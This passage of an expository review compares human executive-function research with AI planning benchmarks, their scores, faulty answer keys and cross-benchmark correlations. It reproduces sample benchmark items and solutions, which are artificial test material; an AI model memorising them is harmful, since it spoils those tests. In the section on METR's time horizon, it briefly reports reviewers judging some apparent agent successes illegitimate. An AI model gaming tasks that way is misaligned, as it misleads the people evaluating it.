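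To see how stable these results were, Karr and colleagues used the published correlations from 21 samples to simulate 5,000 datasets per sample, each with as many people as the original. They fitted seven models to every dataset. A model passed if the software found a valid solution and the fit met a standard threshold. The table gives average pass rates under the more lenient thresholds. Most entries are ranges because the researchers used two measures of fit.

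| Model | Original samples in which researchers accepted it | Simulated adult data: pass rate | Simulated data for school-age children and adolescents: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 8 (17%) | 8–13% | 32–36% |
| Two factors | 18 (39%) | up to 36% | up to 35% |
| Three factors | 14 (30%) | 25–32% | 11–21% |
| Nested | 4 (9%) | 41–42% | 21–31% |
| Four or five factors | 2 (4%) | not tested | not tested |

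Every model failed more often than it passed. The models the original researchers chose for their own samples passed 33–44% of the time, and 8–15% under stricter thresholds.

Small samples partly explain the low pass rates. On average, the studies had a 44% chance of demonstrating a close fit even for a model that was exactly right. Yet nearly all the published models fitted very well, which led Karr and colleagues to suspect that studies with well-fitting models were more likely to be published. The simulations may also make the models look worse than they are, because they treat each set of published correlations as the true population values and then add a second round of sampling noise. A correct model could therefore fail often. The low pass rates are a reason to distrust any one study's count of factors, but they do not show that the factors are imaginary.

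The review also shows that researchers have labelled the tower puzzles inconsistently. Four of the studies of children and adolescents used a tower task to measure inhibition. A child's score on a very similar puzzle could therefore count as evidence about planning in one study and about inhibition in another.

### Is inhibition one ability?

The tower puzzles cannot be measuring inhibition if inhibition is not a single ability. In *Individual Differences in Inhibitory Control*, Gärtner and Strobel (2021) gave six inhibition tasks to 190 adults in Dresden. They expected two closely related factors, one for holding back a response and one for ignoring distractions. They could not find a satisfactory model using the usual scores, which are based mainly on response times. Only three of the six tasks loaded significantly on their factors, and 77 to 95% of the variation in the tasks remained unexplained.

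Differences in how people trade accuracy for speed can hide a real correlation. To account for this, Gärtner and Strobel tried a score that combines speed and accuracy by dividing the average time for correct responses by the proportion correct. A person who averages 600 milliseconds and gets 80% right scores 750, the same as someone who averages 750 milliseconds without an error. The fit improved to mediocre, but two of the six tasks still did not load significantly.

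Gärtner and Strobel suggest that task impurity may have hidden a real inhibition ability, or that there may be no common inhibition process. They note that tasks for updating and switching also correlate weakly, yet other researchers have extracted factors from them, which favours the second interpretation.

Random error alone does not explain the low correlations well. The antisaccade and Stroop tasks had reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.61, so if they measured the same ability and differed only through random error, their scores would correlate at about 0.75. The observed correlation was 0.07. Both tasks could still measure inhibition to a small degree while mostly measuring other abilities, but then a score on either one would be a poor guide to a person's inhibition.

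### Processing speed

Miyake and Friedman interpret the general factor in the nested model as the ability to keep a goal in mind and use it to guide behaviour. Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The common factor of executive functions*, conclude instead that it measures "nothing but speed of information uptake".

Löffler and colleagues begin their argument with how researchers score executive function tasks. To measure inhibition, researchers often subtract a person's response time in an easy condition from the time in a harder one, hoping to isolate the extra demand on inhibition. This works only if the extra process adds time without affecting the other processes involved. The resulting scores also tend to be unreliable. Löffler and colleagues cite a review of 406 executive function measures in which difference scores for inhibition had an average reliability of 0.63, compared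 with 0.78 for switching and updating scores.

They instead use the drift–diffusion model, a mathematical account of how people choose between two responses. In this model, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold for one response or the other. The drift rate is how fast the evidence builds up on average. Other parameters represent how much evidence the person requires before responding and how long they take to see the stimulus and press the key. Estimating all these parameters together distinguishes a person who takes in information slowly from one who is merely cautious.

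Löffler and colleagues also gave people three elementary tasks that need hardly any executive control. If the general factor reflects an executive ability, drift rates on the executive tasks should have something in common that the elementary tasks can't explain. Otherwise, speed alone can explain the factor.

This challenge matters for planning tests because many of them reward speed, including the puzzle games that Cunningham and colleagues used. But the drift–diffusion model applies to quick choices between two options, while a tower problem involves a series of moves and can take up to a minute. The finding therefore does not show that tower scores measure only speed.

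Some evidence also suggests that executive functions overlap in ways that basic speed does not explain. Huizinga and colleagues corrected their switching scores for speed on a simple task. Among the 21-year-olds, better switching still went with better working memory, with a correlation of 0.54 in absolute value. But the correlation was close to zero at ages 11 and 15, and one simple task is a limited measure of speed.

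### Planning as a composite

The researchers behind the three-factor model have replies to some of these criticisms. They never expected single tests to agree closely, since impurity and low reliability both weaken correlations. In *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology*, Snyder, Miyake and Hankin (2015) list both tower puzzles among the "less specific" tests and advise researchers studying executive function in general to use several more specific tasks instead. The nested model also avoids part of the objection about inhibition, because it has no separate inhibition factor. But it still implies that inhibition tasks should share the general factor, and Gärtner and Strobel found no factor common to all six of their inhibition tasks.

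Karr and colleagues cite Miyake and Friedman (2012) for the view that planning is a higher-order ability in which inhibition, updating and switching may work together. On this view, planning is a composite and need not appear as a separate factor. A composite score can still be meaningful, just as a decathlon total is a meaningful measure of an athlete even though sprinting and throwing the discus depend on different strengths.

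If planning is a composite, planning tests that emphasise different components may correlate only weakly. Suppose one test depends on inhibition and another on updating, each as strongly as the Tower of Hanoi depended on inhibition in the Colorado study (0.37). Inhibition and updating correlated at 0.63, so the two tests should correlate at 0.37 × 0.63 × 0.37, or about 0.09. This is consistent with the negligible correlations Cunningham and colleagues found between standard planning tests.

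This flexibility is also a weakness, because strong and weak correlations would both fit the theory unless researchers specify the components and their weights in advance. Miyake and colleagues measured three components (inhibition, updating and switching), and their published coefficients imply that these together account for only about 15% of the variation in tower scores. If the puzzle's reliability is about 0.5, as Bishop and colleagues found in children, random error would account for another 50%. The remaining 35% would be consistent differences between people that the three components don't explain.

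Those differences could come from spatial ability, experience with puzzles or a planning ability that is more than the sum of the three functions. To find out, researchers could give a large group of people several dissimilar planning tests, along with good measures of the three functions, spatial ability and speed. If the planning tests still correlated with each other after accounting for all of these, that would support a separate planning factor.

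## What AI planning benchmarks ask a system to do

Most human planning tests are short puzzles or errands, and their results still disagree with one another. The tasks in AI planning benchmarks vary far more. In one, a model writes six steps for stacking blocks, while in another it runs a business for a simulated year. *PLANET* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these benchmarks, counts a task as planning if the system must track states, reason about outcomes and build a sequence of actions toward a goal within constraints. Symbolic puzzles, scheduling problems, business simulations and games against opponents can all fit that definition, but only the last two require much strategic planning.

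### Symbolic planning

A symbolic planning benchmark has formally defined states, actions and goals, so a program can check the answers. A widely used example is PlanBench, which Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2023. According to Li and colleagues, it began with 600 problems from Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, and 285 from Logistics, in which trucks and planes deliver packages.

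In Blocksworld, the solver can pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block or unstack it. Only one block can move at a time, and it must have nothing on top of it. Suppose block C sits on block A, and B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
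4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The goal has two parts, and a solver that takes the shortest route to either part alone has to undo it later. Stacking B on C buries A at the bottom. Clearing A and stacking it on B means B can't be moved onto C, because A is on top of it. As in the Tower of London, the solver has to pass up the move that seems to bring the goal closer.

The model gets every relevant fact at the start, and only the actions in the plan change the situation. PlanBench also has tasks in which the model checks a plan, finds an optimal one or replans, and versions of the problems disguised with misleading names.

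ACPBench Hard, a benchmark from IBM researchers, covers smaller pieces of the same reasoning. Some questions are about which actions are possible in a given state. In the starting position above, the only possible actions are unstacking C and picking up B. Other questions are about what an action would change. A model can answer many of these questions without producing a plan.

### Scheduling under constraints

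Natural Plan, a benchmark from Google, has three tasks: finding a time for a meeting, planning visits to friends around a city, and arranging a trip between cities. In a sample problem that Li and colleagues reproduce, a visitor arrives in San Francisco's Marina District at 9:00 a.m. James will be at Alamo Square, 15 minutes away, from 3:45 to 8:00 p.m., and the visitor wants to spend at least 75 minutes with him.

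With one friend, this is only arithmetic. If we add an invented second friend, who will be in the Marina District from 4:00 to 6:00 p.m. and wants at least an hour, the order of the visits matters. If the visitor sees James first because he is available first, that meeting lasts until 5:00, and the visitor gets back at 5:15 with only 45 minutes left for the second friend. The visitor can meet both by seeing the second friend from 4:00 to 5:00 and James from 5:15 to 6:30. The real problems become harder in the same way, as adding friends creates more conflicts between time windows.

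In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that these tasks are closer to constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that break none of the rules. Calendar scheduling is the clearest example because the answer is a single time slot when everyone is free. It hardly counts as planning if planning means working out a sequence of actions.

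TravelPlanner adds tool use. The agent gets one of 1,225 travel requests and searches about four million entries for flights, restaurants, places to stay and other details. It then writes an itinerary that must fit the dates, the budget and the traveller's preferences. A bad itinerary could result from poor searching or poor planning.

*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), released in May, has more than 30 types of task, including timetables, staff rosters, delivery routes and emergency response. The model gets all the information in the prompt. Its software builds each problem from one to three basic constraints (such as a capacity limit), up to two of medium difficulty (such as sharing work fairly) and at most one hard one (such as recovering from a disruption). If a test model solves the problem completely, the software writes a harder version. Each plan is then checked against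 a list of requirements.

Earlier benchmarks were much narrower. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, nine of eleven covered only one type of task, and seven had "travel" or "trip" in their names. A high score on one of the travel benchmarks may mean only that a model is good at planning trips.

Zhao and colleagues also trained models on PlanningBench problems, and the models improved on two travel benchmarks they had not trained on and on tests of instruction following. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the training teaches general skills such as integrating constraints. The result also raises a question of discriminant validity, because scores on a checklist of requirements may reflect careful instruction following as much as planning.

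### Recent scores and faulty answer keys

La Malfa and colleagues tested several models on PlanBench and Natural Plan, using 50 problems per task and three runs. The scores below are from a 2026 version of their paper. The middle column gives scores for GPT-5.4 in a harness where it translates each problem into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and passes the translation to a conventional planning program.

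| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planning program | Gemini-3-flash alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench: depots | 21% | 90% | 99% |
| PlanBench: logistics | 49% | 100% | 97% |
| PlanBench: disguised Blocksworld | 33% | 100% | 97% |
| PlanBench: disguised logistics | 7% | 100% | 98% |
| Natural Plan: calendar scheduling | 83% | 85% | 93% |
| Natural Plan: meeting planning | 85% | 81% | 84% |
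| Natural Plan: trip planning | 5% | 3% | 98% |

In the last row, GPT-5.4's trip plans are hardly ever marked correct and Gemini-3-flash's almost always are, but this gap may not reflect planning ability alone. La Malfa and colleagues checked Natural Plan's answers by hand and found an ambiguity about travel days. The answer key counts the day of a flight as a day in both cities, so someone with five days who wants three in Rome and three in Paris can fly on day three and count it twice. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the departure city, which would make the trip six days long.

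La Malfa and colleagues name only those two models, but the same reading could explain much of GPT-5.4's 5% score. If so, the score reflects a convention about counting days more than the ability to plan a route. In calendar scheduling, some problems have several valid solutions but the answer key lists only one, so a model can lose credit for a correct answer.

The scoring method adds noise. La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to check whether each plan matched the key. When it scored the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the success rate varied by an average of 6.8 percentage points per task, and by 12 points for meeting planning. The drop from 85% to 81% in the table is therefore too small to interpret.

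Noise in the judging cannot explain the gap of 48 to 90 points between the two models on PlanBench. The gap might come from a difference in planning ability or from settings such as how long each model reasons before answering. Because the comparison does not separate these causes, it is a poor basis for ranking the models as planners.

### Running a simulated business

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day, so a model that sells nothing goes bankrupt before the year ends. The model searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and collects the cash. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries can be late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business. One run takes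 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, and unsold stock adds nothing to it. If a wholesaler offers a large discount on 300 cans of cola two weeks before the year ends, the agent has to plan its purchase by estimating how many cans it can sell in time, allowing for a late delivery, and turning down the rest, however cheap they are.

On many other days, the agent needs less foresight. It can see what sold and then reorder or change a price, so a sensible routine may earn a lot. According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and to get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. Persistence and bargaining are useful in business, but a model could be good at both and still be a mediocre planner.

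GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard as of 23 September 2026, with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs. Claude Opus 5 had $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 had $10,937. The reported margins for the two Claude models are $2,094 and $1,181, so the $245 difference between them is weak evidence of which is better.

### Games against opponents

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents manage their own machines at the same location. They may trade or cooperate, but each has its own score. Suppose two agents buy cola for $1.00 a can and sell it for $2.50. One could cut its price to $2.00 to win customers from the other. An agent that considers only its own next move will not foresee that its rival may match the cut, which would leave both earning $1.00 a can instead of $1.50.

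An older example is AucArena, a simulated auction that Li and colleagues describe. Each bidder has a fixed budget, say $20,000, and tries to make a profit on a series of items. An item might open at $1,000 and have a resale value of $2,000. Winning it for $1,900 earns $100, but spends money that could have earned more on a later item if the other bidders had run low on funds by then. Good bidding therefore depends on predicting several rounds ahead what rivals will do.

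Some games with several players don't require strategic planning. GAMA-Bench, another collection in the survey, includes the public goods game, in which players choose how much money to put into a common pot that is usually doubled and then split equally. With ten players, each dollar contributed returns 20 cents to the person who gave it, whatever the others do. In a single round, a player who wants the most money should therefore give nothing, and can work that out without predicting anyone's behaviour. GAMA-Bench gives better scores to models whose contributions are closer to zero, so a model could do well by remembering the textbook answer.

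### What the shared label hides

The table compares what these benchmarks demand.

| Benchmark | What the model plans | How far ahead | Feedback on its actions | Opposition | Other demands | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench (Blocksworld) | Moves that rearrange blocks | Typically a few to a dozen or so moves | None in the basic task | None | Reading rules, tracking positions | A valid plan |
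| ACPBench Hard | Parts of a plan, such as the possible actions | Often one step | None | None | Reading rules, tracking states | Correct answers |
| Natural Plan | A meeting time, a day's visits or a trip | One time slot to a whole trip | None | None | Reading, arithmetic with times | A match with the answer key |
| TravelPlanner | An itinerary | A whole trip | Search results | None | Search tools, budgeting | An itinerary that meets the constraints |
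| PlanningBench | Rosters, routes and other schedules | Varies by task | None | None | Reading many requirements, arithmetic | Items on a checklist |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Orders, stock and prices | Up to a year | Sales and emails | Suppliers who bargain or cheat | Tools, notes, arithmetic, negotiation | Final bank balance |
| Vending-Bench Arena | The same, alongside rivals | Up to a year | Sales, emails and rivals' behaviour | Suppliers and rival agents | The same, plus predicting rivals | Each agent's own result |

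Stacking blocks according to a valid plan and making a profit over a year require few of the same abilities. A conventional search program can solve small Blocksworld problems perfectly but could not read a supplier's email. A language model might run a vending machine profitably even if it couldn't find the shortest plan for stacking a dozen blocks.

Results from La Malfa and colleagues' planning program provide some direct evidence that PlanBench and Natural Plan make different demands. The program raised GPT-5.4's PlanBench scores to between 90% and 100% but barely changed its Natural Plan scores. If searching for a valid sequence were the main difficulty in both benchmarks, the program should have helped with both. However, GPT-5.4 already did well on two of the Natural Plan tasks, and the ambiguous key may have lowered its score on the third. The program also raised the smaller GPT-5-mini's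 score on Natural Plan's meeting planning task from 24% to 53%. The benchmarks' demands probably overlap, but the two are not interchangeable.

Very little of what these benchmarks ask for is strategic planning. The Blocksworld problems are short and have no uncertainty or opponent. Scheduling problems often have limited resources and competing goals, and PlanningBench's hardest constraints include conflicting objectives and recovery from disruptions. But the model usually writes one plan from a complete description, and nobody reacts to it. Vending-Bench 2 has a long horizon, scarce cash, uncertain sales and suppliers who respond. The Arena adds rivals with their own plans. These two are the clearest tests of strategic planning in the table, but they also involve the most abilities other than planning.

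### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how AI agents handle long tasks is the time horizon, which METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, publishes for each model it tests. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete in half of its attempts. The tasks mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

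To calculate it, METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the 228 tasks have an expert's estimate instead. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α − β log<sub>2</sub> *t*

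where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. A more capable model has a higher α, and β describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so *t* = 2<sup>α/β</sup>. For example, if α is 7, β is 1 and *t* is in minutes, the 50% horizon is 128 minutes. The same model's 80% horizon is only about 49 minutes.

GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. GPT-5's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third and always fails on another third, so something other than length must account for the difference.

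The figures for newer models are much higher and less certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in March 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. As of October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. It also reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate.

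The trend is more reliable than any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

On 20 November 2026, METR released an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that models are still weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

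A long time horizon does not necessarily mean deep planning. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so repetition alone does not make a task longer. But its example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that the engineer could not have planned for. The work takes hours because the engineer has to try things, remember the results and adjust, and may never look more than a few steps ahead. A six-move Tower of London problem, by contrast, takes a person less than a minute but can require looking ahead to the last move.

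The time a task takes humans is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

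### Separating planning from execution

When an agent fails a long task, the final score does not show whether it had a bad plan or carried out a good one badly. To separate these two kinds of failure, *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) scores plans without running them.

One benchmark has 4,209 cases. In 1,109 of them, the model gets a request and a set of tools and writes a complete plan, naming the tool for each step, its inputs and the reason for using it. In another 900, the model sees a partly finished task, including what the tools have returned so far, and chooses the next one to three actions. The other cases add irrelevant tools, replace a tool's output with an error, or present an impossible task that the model should refuse.

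A language model judges whether each plan is correct, grades it from 0 to 1 and labels its errors. A plan can have more than one kind of error. The table shows four of the twelve models.

| Model | Complete plan: correct | Broke a constraint | Logic error | Next actions: correct | Broke a constraint | Logic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 77.4% | 5.9% | 16.3% |
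| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 16.7% | 6.9% | 80.1% | 4.3% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 24.4% | 11.4% | 77.3% | 3.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 43.7% | 36.4% | 57.6% | 7.4% | 31.3% |

When writing complete plans, all four models broke an instruction or constraint more often than they made a logic error, such as putting steps in an impossible order. Logic errors were more common when the models chose only the next actions. The score for complete plans therefore depends heavily on keeping track of many requirements.

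Irrelevant tools also lowered GPT-5's success rate more when it had to write the whole plan (by 22 percentage points) than when it chose the next actions (by less than 7). Choosing the wrong tool early in a complete plan can spoil the later steps, and the model gets no results that might alert it to the mistake.

This design removes execution failures from the score, but the score still depends on tool knowledge, because a model that misunderstands a tool will write a bad plan. The judge also has to decide whether a plan would work without seeing it run. To check whether better plans help in practice, Sun and colleagues used their benchmark to guide revisions to plans for 400 tasks in two simulated environments. The revised plans improved execution in all three models they tested. Some of that gain may come from giving the model another chance to think about the task.

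Sun and colleagues conclude that planning quality is not a single capability because it varies with the horizon, the feedback and the tools, but their scores do not establish this. Every model did worse on complete plans than on next actions, yet the models ranked in much the same order in both settings, so the two settings could be measuring the same ability at different levels of difficulty.

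## How AI benchmark scores correlate across models

Researchers check whether AI benchmarks agree by copying the design of the human studies, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. They make a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark, then correlate the columns.

Across models, scores on nearly all AI benchmarks correlate strongly with one another, including pairs of benchmarks that have little to do with planning. A correlation between two planning benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that either one measures planning. Human planning tests, by contrast, correlate too weakly to support the idea of a single planning ability.

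### One general factor

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. A single general factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. If the benchmarks share only this factor, the two with the lowest loadings would correlate at about 0.58, and a typical pair at about 0.75. By comparison, the planning games that Cunningham and colleagues gave to students correlated at 0.27 on average.

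The general factor in AI benchmark scores is also larger than the one psychologists find in people. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) writes that a general factor usually explains 40 to 60% of the variance in human test batteries. Krakauer also cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, in which a general factor explained about 66% of the variance among 591 language models.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and settled on eight factors rather than one, with labels such as long-document comprehension, instruction following and graduate-level reasoning. Some of the difference from single-factor analyses comes from method. With 44 tasks, an analysis can identify many factors, whereas ten benchmarks are too few to support eight. Maimon and colleagues also assumed that the factors were uncorrelated, which tends to spread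 a general ability across several of them, and they chose the number of factors partly with a rule that often keeps too many. Their result is a reason to doubt that one number fully describes a model, but none of the eight factors is labelled planning.

### Tests borrowed from neuropsychology

Haznitrama and colleagues wanted tests that would pick up abilities the usual benchmarks miss. Their benchmark, NeuroCognition, adapts three tests that psychologists use with people:

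- **Raven's Progressive Matrices** tests abstract reasoning. The model sees a three-by-three grid of patterns with the last one missing, and has to work out the rules and fill the gap. In the text version, strings of characters replace the pictures.
- **Spatial Working Memory** hides a token in one of several boxes. When the model finds it, the token moves to a box that has not held it before. The model loses points for reopening boxes it should know are empty.
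- **The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test** asks the model to match cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, using only feedback on whether each match was right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning.

None of these is a planning test, although the box search comes close. Among the 11 people who took it for comparison, those who described an active planning strategy tended to do better.

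The box search also changes when a model takes it. A person has to remember which boxes are empty, but a model gets a written history of every move. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that this history removes the need to hold information in mind but not the need to use it. The human results support their argument, since people's average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they could see the history too. The box search is almost entirely a memory test for people, so it measures something else in models.

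NeuroCognition scores tracked general capability closely. Across ten models, the average score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, though with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.97. Haznitrama and colleagues present the correlation as validation, but it also weakens their claim that the tests measure distinct abilities.

The best evidence for a distinct ability comes from the picture version of Raven's test. It correlated at only 0.09 with the general average, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, though the second figure is based on six models. The picture version may also measure how well a model reads images, so a low correlation with text benchmarks could come from poor vision. On the box search, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the image, although the text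 contained no new information about the boxes.

The other two tests showed no statistically significant correlation with the benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues had matched them to. Card sorting correlated at 0.24 with a test of switching between tasks, and the box search correlated at 0.43 with a test of tracking information over a long text.

### How generations of models create correlations

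The models in a benchmark study may be years apart in release date and differ a hundredfold in size, whereas the people in a planning study are usually similar in age and education. Newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, and this alone can make scores on two unrelated skills correlate across models as if they measured the same skill.

This invented example covers 12 models from three generations. Each cell gives a model's planning test score, then its translation test score.

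| Generation | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 25, 25 | 25, 35 | 35, 25 | 35, 35 |
| Middle | 45, 45 | 45, 55 | 55, 45 | 55, 55 |
| Newest | 65, 65 | 65, 75 | 75, 65 | 75, 75 |

Within any one generation, the correlation between planning and translation scores is exactly zero, since half of the better planners are good translators and half are poor ones. Across all 12 models, however, it is 0.91, because each generation improved on both tests by 20 points. A researcher who saw only the combined figure might conclude that planning and translation depend on the same ability.

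Studies that mix children of different ages have the same problem, but psychologists can avoid it by testing children of one age. It is harder for AI researchers to limit a study to one generation of models, because each generation contains only a few leading models.

Models are less independent of one another than people are. Many are modified copies of the same few originals, and developers train them on overlapping text from the internet. Developers also know which benchmarks matter and may work to improve on several at once, which would raise the correlations between scores even if the benchmarks didn't draw on a shared ability.

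### Removing the effect of release date

Krakauer tested how much of the general factor comes from models improving over time. The main analysis covers 19 models with scores on five benchmarks: general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). For each benchmark, Krakauer fitted a straight line relating score to release date, then kept only how far each model's score was above or below the line.

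Release date explained 47% of the variance in arithmetic scores and 72% in science scores. The square roots of these shares give each benchmark's correlation with release date, about 0.69 and 0.85. If the two benchmarks had nothing else in common, their scores would still correlate at about 0.58, the product of those correlations.

Removing the date trend weakened the general factor but did not eliminate it. The first principal component, which plays much the same role here as a general factor, explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, with a mean of 0.71. The 90% figure implies that the mean was about 0.87 before, so the variance shared by a typical pair of benchmarks fell from about three quarters to about half.

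The remaining half could reflect a real general ability, but fitting a straight line through release dates is a crude correction. Companies often release a large model and a small, cheap one in the same month, and the large one is usually better at everything. Krakauer's correction removes none of that difference because the two models have nearly the same release date.

Krakauer also calculated correlations within shorter periods, using four of the benchmarks. The mean correlation was 0.90 among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 among seven from the following six months, and 0.43 among four released later. The 0.90 figure is evidence against the idea that correlations vanish within a generation, although a year is a long time in AI and the eight models varied widely in capability. Krakauer suggests that the correlation fell because models became more specialised,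 particularly once developers began training them to reason at length before answering. That may be right, but four models are too few to show it, because a correlation of 0.43 in such a small sample is compatible with almost any true value.

Krakauer's evidence for specialised abilities beneath the general one is also weaker than it looks. After removing the first component instead of the date trend, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. But the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in that component, so once it is removed, each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above average on some benchmarks has to be below average on others. With five benchmarks, this constraint alone produces a mean correlation of about −0.25.

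The correlations that remained after removing the date trend are better evidence of specialisation, because nothing forces them to be negative. Arithmetic and programming correlated at 0.90, and competition mathematics and science at 0.86, but arithmetic and science at only 0.47. Some pairs of benchmarks therefore have more in common than others, even though all of them correlate. As with Lin and Ma's tasks for people, a separate planning ability would have to appear as extra correlation of this kind.

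### Removing the effect of model size

Models with more parameters (the adjustable values a model learns in training) score higher on most benchmarks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that this pattern is so dominant that the "general capability" extracted by an ordinary factor analysis is largely a proxy for parameter count.

Scaling laws, an alternative from computer science, predict a model's performance from its size. One version first condenses benchmark scores into a few capability numbers. Kearns objects that this version doesn't account for measurement error, so it treats every quirk of a benchmark, including wrong answers in the answer key, as part of what the models can do. The resulting numbers also mostly track model size and predict scores on new benchmarks less well than they could.

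Kearns's "structured capabilities model" combines the two approaches. An AI model's size influences its capabilities, and those capabilities, plus some random error, produce its benchmark scores. If two capabilities both improve with size, an ordinary factor analysis may merge them into one factor. Kearns's model can attribute the shared improvement to size and keep the capabilities separate, because some AI models will be better at one of them than their size predicts and worse at the other.

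Kearns fitted all three kinds of statistical model to scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable AI models. The new model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise complexity, and it no longer produced the dominant factor that had stood in for size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

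Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed how more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard answered individual questions from six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. This resembles the nested model from studies of human executive function.

Model size mattered mainly for the general factor. A tenfold increase in parameters had an estimated effect of 1.05 on the general factor and 0.52 on the factor for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge. For the other five benchmarks, the effects were between −0.08 and 0.13. Hardy and colleagues rated the reliability of the general factor's link with size at 0.97 out of 1, so the link hardly depended on which questions they sampled. When larger models do better on a reasoning benchmark, it is therefore mostly because they are better in general,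 and much less because they have more of the specific skill it is named after.

The separate factors still matter because training can move them in different directions. Models trained to follow instructions in a chat scored much higher on the instruction-following factor but lower on the factor for MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories. Such training could therefore raise scores on planning benchmarks that use checklists, such as PlanningBench, without improving look-ahead.

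These results are less certain than those from a study of 4,000 people would be, because many of the 4,000 models on the leaderboard are retrained versions or blends of a few original models. Hardy and colleagues partly accounted for this by grouping models by submitter. The submitter explained about 9% of the variation in scores, twice as much as the models' basic design did.

Whether researchers should remove the effect of model size depends on the question. A company choosing between a large model and a small one wants to know which plans better, even if the large one is also better at everything else. Removing the effect of size would hide a real difference between them. But someone who claims that a benchmark measures planning in particular has to show that its scores reflect something beyond general capability. Neither Kearns nor Hardy and colleagues set out to compare planning benchmarks,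 so their work can't settle whether the scores do.

### A planning score compared with other benchmarks

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes a planning score. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds with unexplained rules. A model first explores a world freely, pressing arrow keys and clicking on cells to learn how things move. It then gets one of three tasks. In the planning task, it must find a series of actions that turns part of the grid into a target pattern. In the other two, it predicts a hidden part of the grid or spots when a rule changes.

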